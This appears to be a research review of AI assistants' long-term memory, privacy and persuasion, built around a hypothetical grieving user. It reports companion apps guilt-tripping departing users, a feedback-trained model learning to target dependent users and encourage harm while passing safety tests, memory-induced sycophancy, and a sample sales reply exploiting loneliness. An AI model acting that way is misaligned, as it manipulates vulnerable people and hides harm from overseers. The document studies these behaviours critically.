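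An assistant resembles a friend in some ways, and a secretary or a diary in others. A friend who knew about Mara's depression might ask how she was feeling, but a secretary would not mention it while typing a letter. A diary would hold everything she wrote in it, but she would see it again only if she opened it. Each comparison implies a different rule for memory, and none is obviously correct. Diamantis expects that in court this uncertainty would favour companies, which have more money and experience than the people suing them and could argue for whichever comparison suited them.

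In reply to the general point, Nissenbaum says that an analyst doesn't need an older practice for comparison. It may be enough to map how the information flows and then consider people's interests, wider values and the purposes of the setting. This helps less with an assistant, because it is unclear whose purposes to use. Helping with whatever the user asks is too broad a purpose to rule out much.

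A better answer is to identify the context by the task instead of the tool. Nissenbaum warns against thinking of contexts as places, and an assistant is a bit like a place where many activities happen. A letter to a landlord is part of renting a home whether Mara types it herself or asks an assistant to draft it, and people already have norms about what a landlord should know. Mara's question about sleeping tablets belongs to health care, even though no doctor is present.

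Judging each use by its context works for three of the four requests, and for the fourth, the subscription, once it is clear whether the assistant is advising or selling. It works less well when Mara chats in the evening with no particular task and moves from a recipe to her marriage. The assistant also has to recognise the setting correctly. Researchers now have benchmarks that test whether models follow the norms of a given context.

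A participant in the study by Taheri and colleagues used one assistant for business and another for personal matters, because repeating a fact was easier than untangling two contexts that had mixed. Taheri and colleagues recommend that assistants separate contexts by default, storing each fact with the context it came from and letting the user widen its scope. That would keep Mara's diagnosis out of her letter. But if her remark that she speaks to nobody were filed under casual conversation, the assistant might not use it when answering a question about sleeping tablets, where her isolation could matter.

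### When the existing norms are bad

The 2010 book concedes that the basic version of the theory is "inherently conservative" because it flags any departure from established practice. Some of those practices may be worth abandoning. People often avoid mentioning a death or a mental illness out of embarrassment or stigma, and an assistant that copied this silence could leave a grieving person as isolated as before. Diamantis cites work by Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, who argue that norm-based analysis can miss the privacy needs of vulnerable people.

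Nissenbaum favours established norms because they may reflect a settled compromise between many interests. She accepts that critics could call this naive, since powerful people often decide which norms become established. The defence is that existing norms are favoured only until there is good reason to depart from them. If gently acknowledging Mara's loss served her better than silence, the theory would allow an assistant to break the norm.

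Norms can also get worse. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, participants tended to doubt that their chats would stay private. If the theory protected only what people expect, a company could weaken their privacy by lowering their expectations. The further tests of interests, values and ends are meant to prevent this, but they rely heavily on the analyst's judgement. Diamantis points out that companies can use these tests to argue that a suspicious flow of information serves the purposes of its setting. For example, a company might say that recommending a paid companion service to a lonely widow is care.

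### A fitting use that still manipulates

A use can match all five parameters and still work against the user. Suppose Mara asks whether to renew the subscription, and the assistant uses her loneliness to choose its words without telling her. She gave it the information and left memory on, no outsider receives it, and her loneliness is relevant to whether she would enjoy the service.

The problem here may be manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Its companion article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), opens with reports that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". Mara's case fits the definition of online manipulation if the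 assistant mentions long, quiet evenings because that is likely to make her renew, and she doesn't know why it chose those words.

Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation can cost people money, but think the deeper harm is to autonomy, a person's capacity to make their own decisions. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply in the same journal, disputes this. It argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy is a question for experiments. Mara might renew after a slanted recommendation and, on reflection, endorse the decision as her own. She would still have reason to object to how the assistant influenced her, and she might have paid for something she would otherwise have cancelled.

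Defenders of contextual integrity can reply that the example passes only a shallow version of their test. Advice is meant to help the person who asks for it. An assistant that uses her loneliness to benefit the seller works against that purpose, so it fails the full test even though each parameter looks normal. Adding a sixth parameter, for how the information is used, would expose the problem sooner. The reply is good in theory, but applying the test requires someone to discover why the assistant chose its words, and covert influence is hard for the user to notice.

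Disclosing the memory behind a piece of advice solves only part of the problem. The assistant could tell Mara, "You said in May that you speak to nobody, so I would keep the subscription." That sentence is relevant and discloses the memory, so it would pass both tests that Taheri and colleagues heard from their participants. It would probably not count as manipulation either, because the influence is no longer hidden. But it would still use her loneliness as leverage if the company profits from the renewal. To judge the advice, Mara would also need to know who gets paid if she follows it.

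## Does knowledge of a person's distress make an assistant more persuasive?

A company that profits from Mara's renewal gains nothing from knowing that she is lonely unless the knowledge affects what she decides. The fear that it will combines four claims:

- assistants can persuade people
- personal data makes them more persuasive
- knowledge of distress adds more than other personal data does
- something in a system's training or its owner's business leads it to use that knowledge

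A company's incentive to exploit loneliness and its model's ability to do so effectively need separate evidence, because either can exist without the other.

### How persuasive assistants are

The evidence that assistants can change people's minds is strong. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of these, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a human or a machine. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the models moved opinions by about 13 points, ordinary members of the public by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite competitive debaters, including four world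 champions, by 8.3.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the model by about 21p.

The models seem to have won by giving people more information. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and the models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to human reply length and speed, the number of claims fell to about 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants' ratings of the arguments and of how much they had learned also fell, by almost twice as much as their ratings of how understood they felt. A model can supply facts about a policy without any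 information about the other person's feelings, so these experiments don't suggest that persuasion depends on emotional insight.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the researchers could detect no effect on a new decision to donate.

Other studies also report large immediate effects. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised petition signing by 19.7 points. However, effects on actions did not track effects on attitudes, so a study that measures only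 opinions may poorly predict what Mara does with her money.

These participants had all agreed to a conversation in which someone tried to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a test closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

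Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly that if every campaign and intelligence agency could use a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible outside experiments. Tadepalli finds no evidence of them.

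This is a good reason to doubt that chatbots are already swaying elections. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they are influencing sales, because elections have public results and polls, while usually only the company can see whether lonely customers renew more often after talking to its assistant.

### What personal data adds

For more than a year, the best-known evidence that personal data helps an AI persuade was *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In this experiment, 900 people debated online for about ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another person, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds of a participant moving towards its side were 81%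 higher than in debates between two people without personal data. Without it, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

The paper originally concluded that the personal data had made GPT-4 more persuasive. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) corrected a calculation error. GPT-4's odds were 49% higher with the data than without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 3% lower to 128% higher (P = 0.07). The result is therefore compatible with a large benefit from personal data and with none.

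A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), gives a more precise answer. In it, 19 models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to put the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it into the model's instructions. They also trained models on conversations that included this information and nine demographic and political facts, and used the same data to choose the most promising of several possible replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points over simply telling it to be persuasive.

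The 81% from the debates and the 0.43 points from the larger study look contradictory, but the two experiments differed in almost every respect.

| | Debate experiment (Salvi and colleagues) | Larger study (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A timed debate in which the researchers told participants which side to defend | An open conversation about the participant's own opinion |
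| Personal data | Six demographic facts | The participant's opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine more facts |
| Measure | Odds of moving towards the opponent on a five-point scale | Average movement on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| What the headline figure compares | GPT-4 with personal data against a human without it | AI with personal data against AI without it |
| Estimated effect of the data alone | Odds between 3% lower and 128% higher | Between 0.22 and 0.64 points |

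The task may have mattered most. People who defend a position often become more attached to it, and in the debates, participants' views tended to harden in every condition except the one where GPT-4 had their personal details. Participants in the larger study had no assigned sides to defend.

The larger study may also understate how much personal information helps a model persuade someone, because people reveal a lot in an ordinary conversation. A participant who spends nine minutes explaining a view on housing reveals more than a list of demographic facts would, and the supposedly unpersonalised models could use all of it. The 0.43 points measure only the effect of adding data from outside the conversation, which is the kind of data long-term memory provides.

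Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found no evidence that AI messages tailored to the reader persuade much more than a single generic message. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports results more favourable to tailoring. In seven small studies across marketing, politics and health, messages that ChatGPT wrote to match psychological characteristics such as personality and moral values influenced people's attitudes and stated intentions. Psychological data may therefore be more useful to a persuader than age or education. But personality is a lasting trait, so these findings may not apply to temporary circumstances such as a recent bereavement.

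Overall, ordinary personal data seems to make AI only a little more persuasive about politics. That finding covers facts like party affiliation, which are very different from what Mara disclosed.

### Whether distress is different

No published experiment appears to have compared the persuasiveness of two otherwise identical assistants, only one of which knew about the user's grief, loneliness or depression. The large persuasion studies don't test long-term memory either, because they gave the model survey answers from the same session. Mara's assistant would be using something she confided months before.

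In the closest recent experiment, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people considered a fictional situation they knew nothing about while an assistant argued against expert recommendations. The researchers varied whether the assistant tailored its case to the participant's context and whether it spoke warmly. People who trusted the assistant more were more persuaded and relied on it more, but neither tailoring nor warmth worked by increasing trust. The cues that did affect persuasion had no detectable effect on how much participants relied on the assistant. This is some evidence against the idea that a warm assistant persuades people by winning their trust. It doesn't show how lonely people would respond, and warmth may matter more to them.

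Research on who is drawn to chatbots offers suggestive evidence at best. *I am here for you* (2025) reports that chatbots with a relational style appeal especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. If the same is true of adults, lonely people may spend more time with these chatbots, which would give the chatbots more chances to persuade them. But liking a chatbot doesn't necessarily make someone more likely to follow its recommendations.

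In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues looked for groups in which AI had an unusually large advantage over human persuaders. Of the 14 demographic, political, psychological and other characteristics they tested, only participants' starting opinion and prior knowledge of the issue reliably affected that advantage. This is weak evidence against the existence of a hidden group of highly susceptible people. However, because the analysis compared AI with humans, it could have missed people who are easily persuaded by both.

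Distress could plausibly make Mara easier or harder to persuade. She might value her evening conversations enough to want to please the assistant, or she might accept its recommendation because she has nobody else to ask. Depression could instead make her less responsive, since people with depression often lose interest in things they used to enjoy. If the subscription renews automatically, a low mood could also benefit the seller without any persuasion, because cancelling takes effort. Nobody can tell from these arguments how large the effect is, or even whether it favours the seller.

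### What an average can hide

The small average effect of personalisation might seem to make a large effect of distress unlikely. It doesn't, because most participants in a general study are not in acute distress. Suppose that 2% of users move by 20 points when an assistant uses what it knows about them, and that everyone else is unaffected. The average effect is then

0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.4 points.

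This is almost the same as the 0.43 points in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Their result could mean that personalisation moved everybody by a trivial amount, or that it had a dramatic effect on one person in fifty and no effect on the rest. In a service with ten million users, one in fifty is 200,000 people.

Researchers would struggle to find those people by running a bigger study of the general public. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, a study would need about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.4 points. If researchers could recruit only the susceptible people, they would need fewer than 20 in each group. The spread of the answers would not reveal the susceptible group either, because including it would increase the standard deviation only from 20 to about 20.2.

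Likewise, the average shift of 1 percentage point with the covert chatbot could mean that a few people were much more affected than the rest.

None of this shows that a susceptible 2% exists. Researchers could read hidden harm into almost any null result by imagining a small enough group with a large enough effect. But bereaved and severely lonely people are not a group invented to rescue a theory, and researchers can recruit them directly.

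### Why a system might use what it knows

An assistant could store Mara's disclosures for years and never use them against her. It would do so only if a company wanted it to, or if training produced that behavior without anyone asking for it.

Companion apps show that the commercial incentive can affect what software says to people. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps responded when a user said goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the app and then announcing that it was leaving. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand.

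Five of the apps used emotional manipulation in 37.4% of their replies on average. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and others hinted at a secret or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, never used emotional manipulation. It focuses on wellbeing, and its owner is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit. The audit can't show whether anyone at the other companies planned the manipulative replies or whether the models learned them in training, but Flourish shows that a companion app can avoid them.

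The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people in the conversation. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and choose a farewell message, and showed each person one of six replies. After a neutral goodbye, people on average stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the companion said it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. After a needy reply, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", they stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.93 messages.

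Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

In another experiment, people who read the needy reply were much more likely than those who read a neutral one to say they would stop using the app. The reply that aroused curiosity did not have this effect. A company that cared only about engagement would therefore do better to arouse curiosity, a subtler tactic that users are also less likely to complain about.

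These findings support the claim about motive more than the claim about distress. The experiments used fixed replies that drew on no information about the participant. The "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. De Freitas and colleagues accept that a much longer or more intimate relationship might strengthen appeals to guilt, but they did not test one.

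*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) gives an example closer to a cancelled subscription. When users tried to delete their Character.ai accounts, a message asked whether they were sure and referred to "the love that we shared". This too appears to be a standard message, but a company with access to long-term memory could replace it with one that mentioned the user's own losses.

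Training could also produce leverage without any such plan. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in a simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. A second model played the users and rated the first model's replies. The researchers trained the first model to give more replies like the highly rated ones, then repeated the cycle.

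In one setting, the simulated users talked to a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use. Most gave good ratings to sound advice. A few rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on it. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the descriptions. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

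The background descriptions worked much like entries in long-term memory. They contained information about the person that was not in the current request, and the model learned how to use it during training, though no one had instructed it to look for dependent people. A note that Mara is loneliest in the evenings and responds well to warmth could work the same way if an assistant learned from ratings or renewals.

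The behaviour was also hard to detect and remove. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples during training improved their test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The study shows that training on feedback can teach a model to single out vulnerable people, but it does not show how often this happens in commercial products. Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected trouble and wrote the rules that made some simulated users reward harmful replies. The model was also small even for 2024, and models and safety training have changed a great deal since then, which limits what the study can show about today's assistants.

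In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues built a system that compared at least 12 possible replies at every turn and sent the one it predicted would do most to change the person's mind. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, which made it roughly as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. A company could use the same technique to get customers to renew, without telling the system which weaknesses to look for. Across the study, methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

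However, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that safeguards can work. They instructed several models to argue for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 3,996 Americans. Most of the models could do either, but GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories, and telling models to give only accurate information greatly weakened their case. An accuracy rule would do little for Mara, because an assistant can use what it knows about her distress to persuade her without saying anything false.

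### Two replies about the subscription

Suppose that in September Mara asks her assistant whether she should renew, and that its company receives the money. It might reply:

> Your plan renews on 2 October for £120. It covers two people, and the plan for one person costs £70. If you haven't used it much lately, you could cancel now and rejoin later at the same price.

Or it might reply:

> I'd keep it. Evenings can feel long when the house is quiet, and it helps to have something familiar that the two of you enjoyed.

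The first reply gives her facts she can check and makes it easy to cancel. It may draw on knowledge of the death, since it mentions the plan for one person, but it uses that knowledge to save her money. The second contains almost nothing that would help her decide. If it works, it does so by reminding her how lonely she is and presenting the subscription as the remedy. It also makes cancelling feel like another loss.

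The experiments on open persuasion are a better guide to this request than the eight-week study, because the covert chatbot had to wait for an economic policy to come up, whereas Mara has raised the subject herself and asked for a recommendation. It also doesn't help her much that persuasive effects fade. A change of opinion has to last until election day to affect a vote, but Mara can renew with one click before the effect fades. In the donation experiment, the effect had disappeared within five months, but the charity had already received the money.

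It is less clear that the second reply would sell more subscriptions than a dense, factual sales pitch. In the 2025 study, moral reframing and deep canvassing, a method built on listening and personal stories, did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. De Freitas and colleagues found that neediness kept people talking for less time than curiosity did. But most of this research is about politics or whether people stay in a chat. Evidence about policy may have little bearing on a widow's decision whether to keep something that reminds her of her marriage, and conversations packed with information seem better at changing people's opinions than at getting them to act.

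Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied what happens when companies build commercial influence into conversations with AI. In their experiment, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 people chose an e-book using either an ordinary search engine or an AI assistant. This is closer to Mara's situation than a debate about policy, though choosing a book is much less personal than her decision.

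If the factual pitch is just as effective, keeping Mara's loneliness out of memory would prevent the second reply but leave the company with most of its power to persuade her. She would then need protection from biased recommendations whatever the assistant remembers. If the second reply is much more effective on people like her, the case for a rule specifically about remembered distress is stronger.

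### An experiment that would settle the question

To find out, researchers would have to recruit people who are lonely or recently bereaved, because a general sample might include too few of them. Each participant would first talk to an assistant about their life and receive a paid subscription to a modest service. A few weeks later, they would ask the same assistant whether to keep the subscription or take its remaining value in cash.

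The researchers would randomly give the assistant either no memory of the earlier conversation, a note about neutral matters such as the participant's hobbies and diet, or a note of the same length about the participant's distress. They would also vary whether the assistant was instructed to advise the participant well or to increase renewals. The most important comparison would be between the two notes when the assistant was instructed to increase renewals, because it would separate the effect of knowing about someone's distress from the effect of knowing anything about them.

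If half of the people in the neutral group renewed, the study would need about 390 people in each of those two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. To detect a rise to 55%, it would need about 1,600 in each. Both sizes are feasible, since several existing studies had many thousands of participants. A comparison group of people who were neither lonely nor bereaved could show whether distress makes people easier to persuade even when the assistant knows nothing about it.

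Renewals alone would not show whether the assistant had harmed anyone, because a lonely person might be glad to have kept the service. The researchers should therefore contact participants again after a month, explain what the assistant had been told to do and offer everyone a chance to reverse their decision. If people in the distress group changed their minds more often, that would suggest the assistant had exploited them. An ethics committee would rightly insist on small sums, full refunds and the exclusion of anyone at acute risk.

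A cheaper test, with no human participants, could show whether current assistants already behave this way. Researchers could invent pairs of users who differ only in whether the assistant's memory includes a note about loneliness, and have each ask hundreds of times whether to renew a subscription sold by the assistant's own company. If the assistant recommended renewal more often to the lonely user, or mentioned their quiet evenings when recommending it, it would be using remembered distress to sell. Researchers would still need the experiment with real people to find out whether the sales pitch worked.

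## Can a model keep a memory and use it only where it belongs?

Suppose the company behind Mara's assistant doesn't want to exploit her. It lets the assistant remember what she said in the spring and instructs the model to use it only where it is relevant. This use rule protects her only if the model follows it. If models can't follow it reliably, the company has to either keep her diagnosis out of memory or have other software decide when the model sees it.

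The letter to her landlord can go wrong in two ways. Assume that the lease is in both names and that Mara asks for a letter to get it changed. The assistant might write:

> I have been living with depression since the spring and would be grateful if we could update the lease.

This reveals her diagnosis, which the landlord doesn't need to know, and leaves out her husband's death, which he does. A fair test of use rules has to count both errors, because an assistant that ignored its memories would avoid only the first, and one that put everything it remembered into the letter would avoid only the second.

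### Facts that reach the wrong person

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models use remembered facts only where they belong. The researchers used a language model to invent ten adults, each with about 147 facts from nine areas of life, including health, money and housing. They gave each tested model all of one person's facts, in the format ChatGPT used for its memories in September 2025. The model then had to write a message for a stated purpose to a stated recipient, such as a loan officer, an employer or a landlord. Each invented person had about 46 of these tasks.

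To score the messages, the researchers needed to know which facts belonged in each one. Each person had thousands of pairings of a fact with a message, too many to label by hand, so the researchers used GPT-5. It judged every pairing ten times in each of three roles taken from well-known privacy surveys: someone who guards their privacy closely, a pragmatist and someone unconcerned about privacy. The researchers kept a label only when all three roles agreed. In an average task, about 7 facts were necessary, 84 were inappropriate, and the other 56 or so were ambiguous and did not count toward the score.

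Each model wrote every message five times. The table shows how many facts each model revealed at least once in a message where they did not belong, and how many of the necessary facts its average message included.

| Model | Facts revealed at least once where they did not belong | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
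| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o revealed the least, but it also left out more than half of the facts its messages needed. Every model included less than 60% of the necessary facts.

The first column counts a fact as revealed if the model leaked it even once in about 230 attempts, so GPT-5's figure does not mean that a quarter of its messages contained a leak. After one task, GPT-5 had revealed only 0.1% of a person's facts inappropriately. After 40 tasks the figure was 9.6%, or about 14 facts, and with five attempts at each task it reached 25.1%, or about 37. The model also leaked different facts when it received the same prompt again, so a first draft without leaks is little evidence that a second will have none.

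Small error rates add up in this way because each message is a new chance to fail. If a fact has probability *p* of slipping into any one message, and the messages are independent, the chance that it slips into at least one of *n* messages is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each message independently has a 1% chance of using a memory where it doesn't belong, the chance of this happening at least once is about 5% over five messages and 63% over a hundred. A company could easily miss the fault in a short test, but a regular user would probably run into it.

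The models often identified the right area of life but not the right details within it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial facts it needed, but also 14% of those it had no reason to see. Similarly, a model that rightly tells Mara's landlord about the death might also describe how alone she has been since. The models made cruder mistakes too. One message to a landlord about lease terms included the date a nursing board had suspended the user's licence.

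Some features of the test make the models look worse than they might in a real product, and others make them look better. The researchers told the models in the prompt that the memories "should be considered" in constructing a response, which encourages overuse. But the judge, another language model, counted a fact only if the message stated it in full, so a letter that mentioned "a difficult year for my health" would have passed. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage, since it supplied the labels. The researchers also dropped the ambiguous pairings, which are the cases on which people disagree and could include Mara's bereavement, depending on the lease.

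Mireshghallah and colleagues also tried some obvious fixes. Larger Qwen3 models did better, but the gains levelled off. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced inappropriate disclosures with little loss of completeness. Telling GPT-5 to be more careful about privacy also reduced them, but it then left out more of the information the messages needed.

When the researchers added further inappropriate facts to GPT-5's memory and kept the necessary ones the same, the model leaked more and its messages became no more complete. This result favours storage rules, because storing a fact that will never be useful only adds risk. It is harder to decide whether to store Mara's diagnosis, which is inappropriate in one of her requests and possibly important in another.

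### Memories that distort answers to the user

A memory can also spoil a reply that only Mara will read. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 short lists of memories, each paired with a question. In 200 cases, the memories came from a different part of the user's life and were irrelevant to the question. Another 200 tested whether remembered beliefs or traits made the model sycophantic, so that it agreed with or flattered the user at the expense of accuracy. In the last 100, the model needed a memory to answer well. Each model answered every question in the first two groups three times, and a single bad reply counted as a failure on that question.

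| Model | An irrelevant memory affected the reply | A memory made the reply sycophantic | The reply missed some or all of a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 91% | 100% | 12% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

These rates are much higher than users would meet in practice, because the researchers used a search procedure that kept changing the memories and questions until several models failed. They then checked the results on three other models. The memories still caused the failures. When the researchers swapped the memories at random between the irrelevant-memory cases, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Human judges also ranked eight of the models in much the same order as the automatic judge did.

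GPT-5.2 let irrelevant memories affect its replies in only 4% of cases that researchers designed to cause this. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never missed a helpful memory and still did far better than most models at leaving out irrelevant ones. Across the 18 models, these two abilities were only weakly related. A model therefore doesn't have to miss helpful memories to leave out irrelevant ones, although GPT-4o seems to have done both.

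One recurring mistake was applying the user's circumstances to somebody else. If Mara asked how to help a colleague who sleeps badly, a model might write as though the colleague were grieving.

Almost every model failed almost every sycophancy case, so the benchmark can't show how much memory matters in ordinary use. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea because it uses real conversation histories. Thirty-eight students in the United States used a chatbot for two weeks, and the researchers condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. They then gave the profiles to five models, along with ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the person was in the wrong.

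Memory profiles raised the rate of sycophantic replies by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 30% without any history), 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 (from 36%) and 16 points for GPT-4.1 Mini (from 73%). They made no significant difference to GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, so the effect is common but avoidable.

The full conversations had a much smaller effect on the first three models, adding 12, 2 and 4 points, even though the profiles only summarised those conversations. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise that came with each profile may have mattered more than the profile's contents. If so, companies could reduce the problem by rewording the instruction, without deleting anything.

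Suppose Mara asks whether she was wrong to miss a friend's wedding without sending word. An assistant that remembers her loss might assure her that she did nothing wrong, even though an apology could win back one of the few people she might still talk to. But her grief is a real excuse, and a good answer would consider it. Jain and colleagues wrote their dilemmas to suit any student, so their results don't show whether models can distinguish a fair allowance for grief from flattery.

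### How a remembered fact draws out more

Both benchmarks start from a fixed set of memories. In practice, what an assistant remembers affects what it writes, which affects what the user tells it next. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) studied this loop with 300 simulated users. Each had 24 personal attributes, such as age, income and marital status, taken from a real, anonymous respondent to a US census survey. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users. Four newer models played the assistant: the Luna and Terra versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and two open-weight models, DeepSeek's V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

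Each user had 80 conversations with the assistant. The assistant wrote a summary after each one, but it could read its earlier summaries while chatting in only half of the runs. At the end, the researchers checked what percentage of attributes a model could correctly infer from the full set of summaries. It was between 56% and 65% when the assistant had used its memory, and between 50% and 57% when it had not. Using the memory added 5 to 8 points, but most of what the model could infer would have been in the summaries anyway.

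The extra disclosures came in response to what the assistant wrote. In their opening messages, users revealed attributes at nearly the same rate with or without memory. In later messages, they did so 18.5% of the time with memory and 12.1% without. More than a third of the replies written with memory used a fact from an earlier conversation, often by taking it for granted. For example, an assistant might write to Mara, "Since you're running the house on your own now, try batch cooking," and she might answer, "Yes, and my sister has moved away too." The next summary would then include her sister's move.

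The assistant's mistakes can also lead users to reveal information. Suppose the assistant has an old note that Mara is married, and its draft to the landlord ends with a line for her husband's signature. To correct it, she has to say that he has died. If she lets it pass, the error may stay in the record and reappear later. The simulated users corrected only 31% of the wrong facts the assistant carried forward. When the researchers told them not to state any of their attributes, they corrected 3%.

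Declining to answer did not solve the problem either. In the runs where users withheld their attributes, those without health insurance refused to discuss it three times as often as those who had it. After a refusal, the model's next guess moved towards "not insured", so it became more accurate about uninsured users and less accurate about everyone else.

Kaneko and colleagues tested whether the loop reinforces itself by removing every mention of certain attributes from the assistant's replies for ten conversations. New disclosures of those attributes fell by 2.3 times as much as the effect on the next message would predict, because each mention had been leading to further mentions.

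Eight people also took part in a pilot that switched memory on and off every five conversations. The researchers asked them not to state any of eight attributes directly. For all eight people, more attributes could be inferred while memory was on, and seven had at least one attribute correctly inferred that they did not remember stating. This supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size. The attributes were also census facts. "Widowed" was one of the possible values, but loneliness and grief were not, and people may be less ready to confirm that they feel despair than to confirm their marital status.

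Kaneko and colleagues then added an instruction telling the assistant not to state, presuppose or ask the user to confirm any listed attribute unless the user raised it in the current conversation. The assistant could still use what the user had asked for, tried or preferred. In the two open-weight models they tested, the share of attributes that could be inferred fell from 58% to 53%, the same as without memory. Helpfulness ratings hardly changed. Ratings of how well replies fitted earlier conversations fell from 4.5 to 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.2 without memory.

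This seems to conflict with the finding that privacy instructions made GPT-5's messages less complete. The results probably differ because the instructions required different things. The letters and applications had to include some personal facts, and the model had to judge which ones. Kaneko and colleagues instead gave it a list of things not to bring up, and most everyday help does not depend on mentioning them. Models may be able to follow a clear prohibition well before they can reliably apply a rule such as "include only what is necessary".

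### What the remedies cost

Besides giving the model instructions, a company can filter what enters memory, separate memories by subject, limit which ones the model sees, or delete them after a time. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these methods with the PersistBench questions on seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

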